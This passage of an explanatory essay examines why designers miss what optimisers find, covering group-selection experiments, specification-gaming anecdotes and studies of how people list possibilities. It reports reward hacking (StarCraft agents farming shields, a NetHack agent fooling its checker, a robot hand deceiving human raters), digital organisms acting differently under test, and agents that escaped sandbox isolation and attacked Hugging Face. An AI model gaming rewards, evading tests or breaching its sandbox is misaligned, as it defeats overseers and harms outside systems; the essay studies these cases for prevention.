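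However, the table gives averages over all the populations in a treatment, and Wade reported in the text that the populations selected for small size differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade explained that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". Yudkowsky's description therefore fits some of the populations but not the treatment as a whole.

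The detail about female larvae seems to be a mistake. Carlsmith found nothing about it in the paper. If the adults in some populations had mainly eaten females, the sex ratio should also have differed between populations, and the table shows no sign of this. Later research on the same species found that adult females were more cannibalistic than adult males. Flinn and Campbell counted the eggs eaten in four days and found that larvae ate 12, adult females seven and adult males two.

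Yudkowsky writes that "of course" this kind of selection would not favour individuals that restrained their own breeding, yet some of the populations it produced laid fewer eggs. This doesn't show that Wynne-Edwards was right. A beetle that lays fewer eggs may simply be in poor condition, and Wade selected for small numbers directly, whereas in the wild a small population has an advantage only if it helps the group to survive. A forecaster who was certain of either restraint or cannibalism would have been wrong about some of the populations. Mammals can show the same variety. *How to run far* (Garland, Kelly and colleagues, 2010) reports multiple solutions in laboratory mice bred for how much they ran on a wheel.

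Wade concluded that group selection can work. Sinervo says Wade also cautioned that the conditions are stringent, and that it helps to have small groups, quick turnover of groups and very strong selection among them. Later experiments strengthened the case. Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies, all of which found a significant response to group selection, and says the response was always larger than classical models would suggest.

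In a 1978 review, Wade suggested why the models had been too pessimistic. Most of them mixed the members of all the surviving groups before forming new ones, which erased the differences between groups in every generation. Wade had kept each group's descendants together. The models also assumed that the effects of genes add up, but the size of a beetle population depends partly on how its members affect one another. Selecting whole populations can favour combinations that work well together, which selecting individuals cannot do. Goodnight tested this idea with communities of two beetle species. The communities responded to selection, but the response disappeared when he measured each species alone.

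In the ProSocial World article *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that the strength of the effect surprised even supporters of group selection. They would presumably have been glad to predict a strong effect, but failed to because their models were too simple. Wishful thinking therefore cannot be the only reason people misjudge what a process will produce.

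Wilson's favourite experiment also counts against the idea that natural selection always finds ugly solutions. William Muir, an animal breeder, wanted hens that laid more eggs. In one line he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and egg production fell. The most productive hens had laid more than their cagemates by suppressing them, and after six generations the birds were plucking and killing one another. In another line Muir bred from all the hens in the most productive cages. This line became peaceful, and its egg production rose by 160% in six generations.

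In an example with invented numbers, four peaceful hens lay six eggs each a week, 24 in all. In another cage, an aggressive hen lays seven eggs while her three harassed neighbours lay three each, for a total of 16. A breeder who compares individuals will pick the aggressive hen, and one who compares cages will pick the peaceful cage. Most people would expect breeding from the best layers to produce more eggs. To predict the result correctly, they would have to ask how a hen can lay more than her neighbours.

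### Other explanations for the missing option

Yudkowsky also suggests several reasons why people who propose an objective for an AI system overlook options such as the molecular smiley faces. One is the filter described above, which keeps people's brains from searching among options they would hate. Somebody who wants to open a stuck jar, for example, will not think of dynamite.

People may instead filter out options because they are strange, rather than because they are unpleasant. Tiny molecular objects hardly ever solve a problem in ordinary life, so nobody considers them without special effort. This would matter a great deal for strong searches, because their highest-scoring options are often extreme.

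People may also stop considering alternatives too early. They notice that making people happy produces smiles, and conclude that a system built to maximise smiles will make people happy. That conclusion requires making people happy to produce more smiles than anything else the system could do, but they have shown only that it produces more than doing nothing. Yudkowsky thinks that people sometimes picture a system that pursues smiles as a sort of hobby and stops at a reasonable number.

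The last explanation is that people argue for what they want by claiming it serves someone else's goal. An employee who wants a raise will tell the boss that the raise would make the project more efficient, and may come to believe it. Anyone who then suggests a cheaper way to make the project efficient becomes the employee's opponent.

| Explanation | Which options people should miss | What should help |
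|---|---|---|
| They think only of options they like | Unwelcome ones, including quite ordinary ones | Deliberately adopting the optimiser's objective |
| They think only of normal options | Strange ones, including welcome ones | Examples from outside everyday experience |
| They stop once an option helps | Anything better than the first good idea | Asking whether something else would score higher |
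| They argue for their own favourite | Rivals to the option they want | Asking somebody with nothing to gain |

The explanations also imply different reactions when somebody names the missing option. A person who had merely stopped too early should accept it quickly. Yudkowsky reports much more resistance than that and takes it as a sign that people are defending a favourite. But people resist correction in most arguments, and he offers no comparison with other topics.

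Some of the resistance may come from a misunderstanding. Suppose somebody proposes that an AI system should maximise only freedom, and a critic replies that such a system would do harm. The proposer may hear an attack on freedom, when the critic only meant that other things have value too. If so, the resistance should fade once the critic explains this.

The cases described so far suggest different filters. Move 37 is consistent with a filter for normal options, since Go players had no reason to dislike the move, only to find it odd. Cannibalism is normal among flour beetles, and Flinn and Campbell call it a very important factor in regulating their numbers. A biologist who knew the species well and still failed to think of it would be better evidence of a filter for liked options. But Wynne-Edwards and the others were writing about predators in the wild, so we can't fairly blame them for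 failing to predict what Wade's beetles did.

There may also be no special bias. When a problem has very many possible answers, any short list will leave out nearly all of them. Yudkowsky himself observes that in such cases most of the work is in singling out one answer for attention. To show that a filter exists, someone would have to find that people miss unwelcome or strange options more often than other options that score equally well.

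All four explanations are conjectures until someone tests them. An experimenter could invent problems in which the scores are known, and vary whether the best option is pleasant and whether it is strange. People who filter for options they like would miss unpleasant ones even when they were ordinary, while people who filter for normal options would miss strange ones even when they were pleasant. To test whether people stop too early, the experimenter could ask half of them to keep looking. To test the last explanation, the experimenter could pay some participants if a particular option won and see whether they became worse at finding its rivals.

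### The chess player's objection

Good chess players routinely find the opponent's strongest reply, which is the move they least want to see. They could not do this if brains generated only options that their owners like, so the first explanation cannot be true as it stands.

Yudkowsky's answer is that chess players take an extra step, in which they deliberately take the opponent's side and search for moves that rank high by the opponent's goal. Someone predicting an AI system's behaviour may skip this step, especially if they feel warmly towards the system, and keep searching by their own preferences.

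He adds that the step may work only for familiar kinds of goal. People can easily imagine an opponent who wants to beat them, or an AI system that hates them and wants to kill them, because humans have always had rivals and enemies. But no human has ever wanted to fill all available space with the smallest possible smiles, so a person who sincerely tries to take the side of a smile-maximising system may still think only of what a human who liked smiles might do.

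This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. We can explain any result afterwards by saying that people who found an unwelcome option took the other side and people who missed it did not. To avoid this circularity, an experimenter would have to control the step directly, for instance by telling half the participants to work out each option's score before considering whether they like it.

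Chess may also be easier for reasons unrelated to taking sides. The opponent's next moves are few enough to go through one by one, so a player can examine a move they would hate to face without having to invent it. Players also get years of practice with quick feedback on what they missed. Someone predicting how beetles will evolve, or what a new AI system will do, has neither advantage. The chess example shows that people can evaluate options they dislike, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can think of them unprompted.

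### When people's preferences are a good guide

Some of the essay's first readers thought Yudkowsky had gone too far. One wrote that it is fine to base a hypothesis on human experience, and that the mistake is becoming attached to it. Another argued that the warning applies only to processes unlike us, so anyone who applies it to AI has to show that AI is especially unlike us. An AI system produced by human civilisation would, after all, share some of its causes with human minds.

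A third reader pointed out that companies in a market try to maximise profit rather than human welfare, yet they build houses that people like living in. Yudkowsky agreed that this has to do with demand, since people pay for what they want and companies' profits therefore depend on their preferences. Similarly, he said that if people had successfully shaped an AI system's goals, there would be a direct causal link between those goals and their own, so it would be reasonable to expect some resemblance.

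These exchanges suggest a practical test. Anyone who expects a search to produce something they would like should be able to say what makes its objective favour such things. For houses, the answer is that buyers choose them. For the predators, nothing strong enough connected the spread of a gene with a biologist's wish for foxes and rabbits to live in balance. Wynne-Edwards proposed the survival of groups as the connection, but its effect was too weak under natural conditions.

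The test concerns the objective, not the predictor's motives. A proposal can be sound even if its author believes it for bad reasons. As Yudkowsky puts it, the world's stupidest person may say that the sun is shining, but that doesn't make it dark out. The encryption device would outscore art and science even if Schmidhuber had disliked art. A critic therefore has to find the higher-scoring option before asking why others missed it.

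The same applies to people who expect bad outcomes. One reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had wanted AI to be powerful when he estimated how powerful it was likely to become, and whether he hoped it would end death. He answered yes to both. That is a reason to check his estimate carefully, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high.

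## What recorded surprises have in common

Recorded cases show which of the designers' assumptions failed, though they cannot replace the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations. For many cases, we can also ask whether anyone could have spotted the failure beforehand, and how.

### How researchers collected the cases

The two main collections are those by Lehman and colleagues, on evolution in software, and by Dharna and colleagues, on AI more widely. For the first, the organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments put their names to the accounts. Until then the stories had mostly spread by word of mouth, because researchers tend to treat an unintended solution as a nuisance, fix the bug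 and publish only the experiment that finally worked.

Dharna and colleagues present 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. They posted a call on social media and approached people they thought might have a story, including some who had already told them one at a conference. Sixteen of the accounts are new, and ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The team asked some researchers for further details and offered to let contributors read the paper before publication. They left out most staged tests, in which experimenters set up a situation to see whether a model will misbehave.

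Stories change as people retell them, so it is worth checking them with the people involved. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and mutate), once tried to stop his organisms from becoming fitter by testing each mutant separately and deleting any that had improved. In *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, Ellefsen and Clune (2015) write that the test consisted of logic problems and that the organisms evolved to give wrong answers. Lehman and colleagues, again including Clune, write that Ofria measured how fast each mutant copied itself and that the organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying.

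The later version adds that Ofria's first fix failed. He varied the inputs so that the test looked like normal conditions, and the organisms began to perform the tasks that speed up copying at some times but not others. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. In both versions, organisms behave differently under test, but anyone trying to prevent this would need to know which version was right.

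Both collections group their cases mainly by the kind of surprise, such as a badly chosen score or a bug in a simulator. Grouping them by the assumption that failed is more useful for prediction, because a designer can check an assumption before the search starts. These groups overlap because most loopholes depend on several things.

### Assumptions about the objective

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shield points. This seems sensible because a unit that keeps taking damage eventually dies, but units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these units and instead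 repeatedly let their shields recover and damaged them again.

Suppose, for example, that an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it immediately earns a reward of 150. Stripping its shield ten times earns 500 and leaves the unit alive, so it can be attacked again for more reward.

The designers had in effect assumed that each enemy held a fixed amount of reward. They could have checked this by asking whether an agent can earn the same points twice. Anyone who had played against the Protoss knew that their shields regenerate. Asking the same question would have exposed the problem in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent went round in circles hitting targets that kept reappearing.

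After the team removed the reward for damage, the agents still did not fight. Their rewards rose, and the team thought training was going well until they looked at what the agents were doing. The agents had run out of the area where the learning system controlled them. Control then passed to the game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent and won battles for them. To foresee this, somebody would have had to ask what controls the units outside that area.

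Finding the right question can be much harder. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the next creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on a long pole and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole up into the air.

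Krcah's second score was a patch that ruled out one option, and the search found a close variant of it, much as we would expect from the argument about unblocked strategies. Someone might have foreseen this by asking how the lowest block could rise without a jump. A StarCraft player can look up whether shields regenerate, but answering this question requires inventing a creature. A 1994 result by Karl Sims, whose work Krcah was building on, might have helped. Sims rewarded creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that fell over.

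### Assumptions about the verifier

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which players fight monsters and look for an amulet. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play it, with a reward derived from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. One test task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed at this, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time.

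When the researchers examined the agent's games, they found that it stayed on the first level instead of going down to the Oracle's, and hunted for a monster called a yellow mould. Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, which randomly changes the appearance of every monster on the screen each turn. After enough turns, a monster next to the agent often looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. The agent didn't need much luck because each turn gave it another chance, like each extra answer in best-of-$n$ sampling.

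None of the algorithms previously tested in this environment had found the loophole. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the reward from the language model made the search more powerful, so it reached rarer parts of the game. If so, the lack of earlier exploits reflected the limits of the earlier searches more than the soundness of the verifier.

Predicting this would have required knowing that the checking program looked for the Oracle's symbol on the screen and that hallucination changes the symbols. Someone could learn the first fact by reading the program, and an experienced player would know the second. A programmer who asked such a player when the screen shows a monster that isn't there would probably have heard about hallucination within minutes. They might still have dismissed it as too unlikely to matter, since no agent had done it before.

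Human verifiers can make the same mistake. In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a robot hand and judged in which one the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Automated tests can be just as narrow. Lehman and colleagues describe how GenProg, a program-repair system, was given a faulty sorting program to fix. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list.

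Asking what else could make the check pass would have helped in all these cases. That question is more manageable than "What could go wrong?" because it is about one small part of the system.

### Assumptions about the setting

In an experiment published in 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. The algorithm could connect transistors through programmable switches on a real circuit board. The researchers left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, to see whether evolution would use unusual physical properties. A circuit scored points for producing any measurable output, for matching a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping steady.

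One circuit got a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its output frequency fluctuated rapidly. Dharna and colleagues explain that the circuit was a radio receiver. It used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of generating its own signal.

Two assumptions had failed. The first was that a signal that was steady during sampling would stay steady afterwards. The researchers sampled for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio waves were stable for that long. A longer sample would have tested this assumption directly. The second was that the signal came from the circuit. To question that, someone would have had to ask what else in the room could affect the output, and the full list would be long, including temperature, magnetic fields and the mains supply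 as well as radio.

Bird and Layzell had a general warning. Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit. A reader of that result had good reason to expect the next evolved circuit to depend on something in its surroundings, but no way to tell what. Bird and Layzell concluded that such evolution will "potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior".

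The setting can mislead designers in a simulation too. Sumeet Batra and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid robot to find as many ways of moving forward as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that every gait would need some foot contact. Simulations like this usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. When the team removed that rule to see what would happen, the robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

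This result had a very close precedent in work published in 2015, where the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows violated the same assumption on the same measure. Anyone who remembered it could have asked which other parts of a humanoid can touch the ground. Batra and colleagues were still surprised by their result, published in 2024, although the earlier story was well known in the field by then.

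The designers used the height rule to save time, but it also happened to exclude every way of moving close to the floor. When a designer removes a rule or component, it therefore makes sense to ask what else it was preventing.

### Assumptions about limits

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments in quantum optics. It assembled virtual set-ups at random from the components in his laboratory and calculated what each would produce. When a set-up gave an interesting result, the program added that set-up to the list of components so that later ones could include it.

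Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles whose properties match when someone measures them. The "dimension" of the entanglement is the number of matching possibilities. Krenn illustrates this with colours: in a three-dimensional pair, both photons are red, both are green or both are blue. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce one such pair. Each of the three possibilities for the first pair can occur with each of the three for the second, so he took the upper limit to be

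$$3 \times 3 = 9$$

A week later the program had found a state with ten dimensions.

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that each crystal produces one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second one did, and quantum mechanics allows both possibilities at once. The photons' crystal of origin therefore became another property that could be entangled. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, discussed the design for several days before they worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from an experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s.

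To find the error in advance, Krenn could have listed every assumption behind the limit of nine and checked whether his simulator enforced each one. This might not have been enough, because he did not know about Mandel's technique, and he told Dharna and colleagues that nobody had connected it with entanglement before. He could have written "each crystal produces one pair" and gone on believing it. This was probably the hardest of these cases to predict.

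The surprise was also very welcome. It led to a 2017 paper and then to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, which physicists have since used to make further discoveries. Krenn would have been delighted to think of the ten-dimensional state himself, so dislike cannot explain why he missed it. The case fits better with the suggestion that people overlook strange options, or with the fact that any short list leaves most options out.

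Engineers can make the same mistake about a physical limit. One team disabled the motor that opened and closed a robot arm's gripper, and expected the arm only to push a small box around clumsily. The search found ways of striking the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and wedged between them, which let the arm carry it.

### Assumptions about isolation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for the evaluation group METR. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700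 joined the attack.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but the sandboxes all had access to one internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI had assumed that separating the agents' workspaces would isolate the agents from each other. Anyone could have tested that assumption by listing everything the sandboxes shared and checking, for each item, whether one agent could leave a trace there that another could read.

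A second assumption was that the tasks could be completed. Some were accidentally impossible, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. It would have been useful to ask in advance what a very persistent agent does when it has no legitimate way to succeed.

The agents' motive would have been harder to predict. They soon had a way to produce the right answers without solving their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never included such a check. A forecaster who understood the scorer perfectly would therefore have predicted that the agents would simply submit the answers. In the StarCraft and NetHack cases it was enough to know what the system really rewarded, but here a forecaster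 also had to know what the agents believed it rewarded.

A technical report by OpenAI records that agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a *Financial Times* report that earlier testing had prompted a warning to the company that its training approach could produce a breakaway hacking incident. By July, it was easy to suspect that agents might find a way to talk to each other, but harder to foresee hundreds of them co-operating on an attack. We can't judge how much weight the warning deserved at the time without knowing how many similar warnings came to nothing, even though it looks decisive now.

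The evidence is in some ways better than an anecdote, because it comes from the agents' own messages and about 1,300 transcripts. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and the data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

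### Could anyone have foreseen them?

| Case | What the designers assumed | What they could have asked | Who might have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft shields | Each enemy holds a fixed amount of reward | Can an agent earn the same points twice? | Anyone who had played against the Protoss |
| NetHack Oracle | Only the Oracle looks like the Oracle | What else could make the check pass? | An experienced player who knew how the check worked |
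| Evolved radio | The circuit makes its own signal | What else in the room can affect the output? | A radio engineer, perhaps |
| Humanoid on its hips | Moving forward requires feet | What else can touch the ground? | A reader of the six-legged robot story |
| Ten-dimensional entanglement | Each crystal produces one pair | What must be true for nine to be the limit? | Possibly someone who knew Mandel's experiment |
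| Hugging Face attack | Separate sandboxes keep agents apart | What do the sandboxes share? | Staff who knew what happened in May |

In every row, the designers relied on a rule that nothing in the system enforced. In most rows, somebody already knew the fact that would have exposed the problem. Dharna and colleagues give another example from nuclear fusion, where a team trained a controller to hold plasma steady inside a reactor by adjusting magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The reactor's physicists had always known not to use the coils that way, and they asked the team never to do it again. The team might have avoided the problem by asking them beforehand what an operator must never do with the machine.

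The table makes prediction look easier than it is, because the right question is easy to write once you know the answer. A designer who hasn't yet run the search has far more questions to choose from. Suppose a game has 300 features that might matter. Checking them one at a time is tedious but possible. But the NetHack loophole depended on two features together, the hallucination and the way the check worked, and 300 features form 44,850 pairs. A designer who considers only pairs that include the check has 299 to examine. This is a good reason to start from the verifier and work outwards, but it does not help with loopholes that don't involve the verifier.

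To test whether such questions work, researchers would have to settle the list before giving it to people who face an unfamiliar system whose loopholes the researchers already know. They would also have to count the false alarms, because a question that exposes every loophole is of little use if it also produces a thousand false alarms for each one.

Lehman and colleagues write that more experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce, although even they sometimes get comical results from a new simulation. This is the impression of people in the field, and nobody measured it for the collection.

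### How common such surprises are

The collections can't be used to estimate how often searches surprise their designers, because neither includes the searches that went as expected. Together they contain 58 anecdotes. If these came from 1,000 comparable projects, about 6% of the projects produced a recorded anecdote, but if they came from a million, only about 0.006% did.

We can't be sure which way selection biases the record. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so they were bound to receive dramatic ones. But many researchers fix a loophole and forget about it, and no one can report a loophole they never noticed. The StarCraft team discovered what their agents were doing only because they checked the behaviour as well as the reward.

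Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their cases that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but their evidence does not establish it. They suggest surveying researchers as a next step. Systematic audits, which count every run, can measure how often surprises occur.

Selection probably also makes surprises look more predictable than they are. Loopholes that a reader can understand in a page or two are more likely to be included in collections than those that take a specialist weeks to explain, and somebody might have thought of the simpler ones in advance.

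A single case can show that something is possible, as when one robot moves without using its feet. Cases that recur under different methods are more informative. An evolutionary algorithm produced Sims's creatures, which gained speed by falling over, and in 2019 reinforcement learning produced closely related body shapes in a different simulator. Anyone who lets a search design a walking robot's body has good reason to check for bodies that score by falling over, whichever training method they use, even though nobody knows how often this happens.

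## How well people list possibilities, and what helps

A designer who had asked what OpenAI's sandboxes shared, or what else could make the NetHack check pass, might have prevented a surprise. Psychologists have measured how often people think of such possibilities unaided. Their participants thought about parking and cars that won't start rather than AI, but had the similar task of listing everything worth considering.

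### Two or three good ideas out of twenty-five

A laboratory at the University of Oklahoma spent six years studying how people list options before choosing among them. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes two problems the laboratory gave to students. In one, they played student representatives on a committee and listed everything the university could do about its parking shortage. In the other, they looked for ways to house a penniless Canadian friend who wasn't allowed to work in the United States. They had unlimited time and could write down any idea, good or bad.

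To score the lists, the experimenters pooled everyone's ideas and sorted them into a tree. Its limbs were general strategies, such as building more spaces, and its branches were particular versions of each strategy. Other people rated how useful each idea would be. The experimenters then arranged each student's ideas from best to worst and added up the ratings. If $u_i$ is the rating of the student's $i$-th best idea, the score for the best $k$ ideas is

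$$S(k) = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_k$$

They compared this with the same sum for the whole tree. In the parking problem, the ten best ideas in the tree came to 616 points.

The typical student listed about 11 ideas, of which two or three had ratings above 45 points. The tree contained 25 ideas that good, so students missed about 90% of them. These were the five best:

| Idea | Rating | Students who listed it |
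|---|---|---|
| Improve local public transport | 100 | 7% |
| Build a multi-storey car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Mark out more small spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park further away and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and run shuttles | 57.5 | 3% |

The student newspaper was giving the multi-storey car park a lot of publicity at the time, which probably explains why it was so popular.

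The best student came fairly close to the pooled total, which suggests that one person could meet that standard, even though the comparison may look unfair because one person will nearly always list less than a crowd. The cut-off of 45 points was arbitrary, though Gettys expected other cut-offs to lead to similar conclusions.

A second series of experiments tested whether the students had found few good ideas because they weren't trying. One group could earn up to a dollar for each good idea, another earned 50 cents an idea regardless of quality, and a third received no such payment. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant, and all three groups still found only two or three of the good ideas.

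The students also didn't realise how much they had missed. The experimenters asked them afterwards how many good ideas remained, and the median answers were between 2.5 and 3. Gettys's explanation is that people use the same memory search to find ideas and to judge how many are left, so ideas they can't recall are missing from both the list and the estimate.

Missing options matters more to somebody forecasting a search than to a parking committee. A committee with three good ideas can adopt one and do reasonably well, but a forecaster needs to list the particular option that the search will find. If each person independently has a 7% chance of thinking of that option, as with the best parking idea, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is $1 - 0.93^n$. This is about 52% for ten people, and it takes 32 people to reach 90%.

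### Whether experts list more

Gettys's laboratory also tested people on a task with known right answers. Participants were told which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. A list of all but the very unlikely majors would have included the right one about 91% of the time. Ordinary students' lists included it 48% of the time, and professional curriculum advisers' lists 51%. In another experiment, expert mechanics listed almost exactly as many possible causes of a car fault as people without their training.

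Graduate students did far better. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting good students, a subject they knew well. The graduate students produced an average of 26 distinct ideas each. To test whether expertise explained this, Engelmann and Gettys then gave them the problem of the penniless Canadian, on which they had no special knowledge, and compared them with 12 undergraduates. The graduate students still did much better, covering an average of 5.0 of the six general strategies, compared with 3.2 for the undergraduates.

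Engelmann and Gettys credit divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. They measured it with a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects. The median score was 56 for graduates and 30 for undergraduates, but the graduates had already spent hours on a similar task, so practice may have helped them. Test scores correlated with performance at between 0.4 and 0.5, but this was calculated across both groups together, so any other difference between graduates and undergraduates could have contributed to it.

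The experimenters leave the effect of expertise unsettled. To compare experts with others, the laboratory deliberately chose tasks that non-experts could do. But nobody could have predicted the NetHack loophole without knowing that hallucination changes how monsters look. The results show that experts can miss many possibilities even in their own field, but they don't show that a team can manage without experts.

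### What people put under "all other problems"

A designer who knows that a list is incomplete could allow for this by giving a high probability to "something else". Experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, suggest that people set this probability far too low. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a fault tree for a car that won't start.

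The full diagram had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays belonged under each branch. Some saw a diagram without three of the named branches, and should have counted the causes on those branches as "other". For one shortened diagram, "other" should therefore have received 46.8% of the delays, the sum of the shares that people with the full diagram gave to the starting system (19.5%), the ignition (14.4%), mischief (5.1%) and other problems (7.8%). These results come from the three researchers' later account in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

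| Participants | Missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore make a system look safer than a fuller list would.

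Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. The figures in the table are slightly more favourable to the mechanics. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved "other" about 41% of the way to the correct figure, and the students only 16%. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference may be partly chance. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people with more knowledge of a subject were less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

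Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of one but assign it to a branch that is shown, for example by putting a faulty starter cable under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow asked people to list causes and to sort causes into categories, and varied how believable the cover story was. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it where the categories were unclear. Credibility accounted for none of the error. Telling people to be more sceptical of a list is therefore unlikely to help much, because they can't easily think of what it leaves out.

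Asking people to think of further causes sometimes helps. In one experiment that Gettys reviews, participants were overconfident about the explanations in front of them, but less so when the experimenters asked them to list others or a computer showed them some. But asking for too many can have the opposite effect. In *Ease of Recall*, people who had to produce more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task difficult and took the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. This mainly affected people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. So if a team struggles to think of more loopholes, that doesn't mean it has found them all.

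### Scoring options before judging them

Designers can counter the habit of thinking mainly of options they like by deliberately adopting the optimiser's objective. They write the objective down, work out what each option would score, and look for something that scores higher. They wait until after this search to ask whether the result would be welcome.

The most similar experiments give this method little support. Participants in Gettys's laboratory read about guerrillas who had seized a French embassy and taken hostages. Each participant played a guerrilla, a hostage or an adviser to the French president, and listed what the French government would probably do. The role made little or no difference to the lists.

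A follow-up experiment varied what the guerrilla players knew about the French government's objectives. Some read a description of them, some had to imagine them, and some read irrelevant facts about France. Those who read the objectives listed actions that were slightly better for the French than those the other guerrilla players listed. This suggests that a designer should work from the reward code rather than from a general idea of the system's goal. However, the experiments concerned a human government, and nobody had a formula for scoring the options. Gettys also warns that the simulation may have lacked something that makes perspective matter in real conflicts.

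### Pushing unscored variables to an extreme

Stuart Russell's observation that optimisation tends to drive unconstrained variables to extreme values suggests another procedure. The designer lists variables that the objective leaves out, such as noise, electricity use or the condition of the floor. They imagine each one at zero and then at its maximum, and ask whether the score would rise or stay the same. If so, nothing in the objective keeps that variable within reasonable limits.

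No experiment in Gettys's review tests this directly, but Gettys's group separately measured how well people list an object's properties and how well they find uses once they have the properties. For example, noticing that a coat hanger is long, thin, rigid and easy to bend can suggest using it to open a locked car door. Participants who scored above the median on both skills produced 3.6 good explanations per problem in a different task, compared with 2.15 for those below the median on both. Finding uses from given properties was by far the more important skill. Listing the unscored variables is therefore probably the easy part, and a designer should expect to spend longer working out what a system could do with each one.

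The method is also limited by its starting list. Someone who never thinks of the floor cannot imagine it covered in water.

### Guide words

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed a more systematic method in the 1960s, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a plant into small sections and states what each is supposed to do. It then combines that intention with a fixed set of guide words, each of which suggests a way to depart from it. For a pipe that should carry coolant to a reactor, the guide words give the following:

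| Guide word | What might happen in the pipe |
|---|---|
| No | No coolant flows |
| More | Too much coolant flows |
| Less | Too little coolant flows |
| Reverse | Coolant flows backwards |
| As well as | Something else flows along with the coolant |
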